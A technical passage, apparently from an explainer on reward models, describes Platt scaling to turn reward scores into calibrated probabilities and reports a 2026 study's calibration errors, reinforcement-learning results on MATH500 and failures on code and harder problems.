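These experiments don't test whether people can compare responses to different prompts, because existing reward models again supplied the labels in place of human annotators. If a reward model has an arbitrary offset for poems, a new model trained on its cross-prompt labels will learn the same offset. Best-of-n tests don't reveal this, because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

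Human annotators comparing responses to different prompts would need a clear question. If asked "Which response answers its own prompt better?", they would judge each response against what its prompt called for, so a perfect limerick may tie with a perfect tax calculation. They could favour the calculation if asked "Which response is worth more?" These questions lead to different scales, and an annotator asked only "Which is better?" may switch between them. Whitfill and Slocum's stated prices measure what a response is worth without requiring anyone to look at two prompts at once.

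### Turning finished scores into probabilities

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and find out afterwards what its scores mean. They label a small sample of responses as correct or incorrect and fit

P(correct) = σ(a × score + b)

by maximum likelihood. This is called Platt scaling. The number a corrects the size of the gaps, and b moves the point at which the probability is 50 percent.

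Suppose a developer fits a = 1 and b = −3. The two answers to the sum, with scores of 7 and 5, get probabilities of 98 and 88 percent, and the poems, with scores of 1 and −1, get 12 and 2 percent. If both poems are good, the fit can't correct their low probabilities, because a single b shifts every prompt's scores equally, as InstructGPT's subtraction did. Platt scaling therefore gives absolute meaning only to scores that already have the same offset across prompts. If poems have a different offset, the developer needs labelled poems to fit a separate b for them.

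In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) show how far raw scores can be from probabilities. They took a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and applied the logistic function to its scores for individual answers. The resulting probabilities averaged 90 percent, but only 47 percent of the answers were correct. Platt scaling with 100 labels reduced the expected calibration error from 45.5 to 7.3 percent.

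But the calibrated probabilities were still not very informative. Their average squared error was 0.217, compared with 0.249 for giving every answer a probability of 47 percent. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling can't change the order of the scores, so a reward model that often ranks a wrong answer above a right one will still do so afterwards.

The paper's method starts from a different kind of model, which FuturixAI, the company behind the paper, built from a 27-billion-parameter language model. For mathematics, the model outputs a probability in answer to the question "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" The researchers ask the question twice, once with the two possible answers in each order, and average the results. They then apply Platt scaling to the log-odds. With 100 labels, the squared error on the same mix of answers was 0.184.

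For reinforcement learning, they fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled mathematics answers from other language models, and kept both fixed during training. The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turns a raw 50 percent into 36 percent and a raw 90 percent into 85. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward used in training | Correct answers on MATH500 |
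|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language model as judge, calibrated in the same way | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's model, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 76.9% |

A reward that never used the known answers performed as well as one that used them. The probabilities also stayed fairly accurate as the policy changed. Their calibration error over the whole run was 7.4 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the ordinary judge.

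It is less clear that calibration caused the improvement. The training algorithm subtracted each group's mean reward, which cancels any shift shared by all the answers to a problem. No policy was trained on uncalibrated probabilities for comparison. The difference between the two judges was also within the margin of error, and the experiment used one policy and one training run per reward.

### When the fit meets new kinds of answers

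Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the fit from mathematics to other kinds of answers. The figures below are expected calibration errors:

| Kind of answer | Before fitting | With the mathematics fit | After refitting on 100 labels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.4% | 4.8% | – |
| Academic knowledge | 9.6% | 7.4% | – |
| Following instructions | 8.6% | 7.5% | – |
| Graduate-level science | 11.8% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
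| Code | 16.2% | 14.2% | 9.0% |

The fit helped on every kind of answer, but only slightly on code. Of the 487 programs that the model had originally rated more than 90 percent likely to be correct, only 74 percent were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads a program without running it can't identify the unusual input that makes the program fail. Using a hundred labelled programs reduced the error because they showed how often the model was overconfident about code, but they didn't help it identify the faulty programs. For the ordinary judge, the mathematics fit made calibration worse on all four other kinds of answers.

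Calibration also failed on harder mathematics problems. In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The predicted probability of a correct answer averaged 28 percent over the run, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. The policy scored 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent for one trained on the known answers, a difference that was also within the margin of error.

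Bayes' rule explains why such an error is likely. In the data used for the fit, 36 percent of the answers were correct. If that share falls to 17 percent, and correct and incorrect answers otherwise look the same, the log-odds of "correct" should fall by about 1.0 for every answer. A calibrated probability of 50 percent should then drop to 27 percent, but the fixed fit still gives 50. In the main run, by contrast, the policy solved most problems at least half the time, and the reward slightly underestimated its accuracy. A successful policy keeps changing the share of correct answers, so a developer who relies on calibrated probabilities has to keep labelling new answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but have not yet tested whether this corrects the error.
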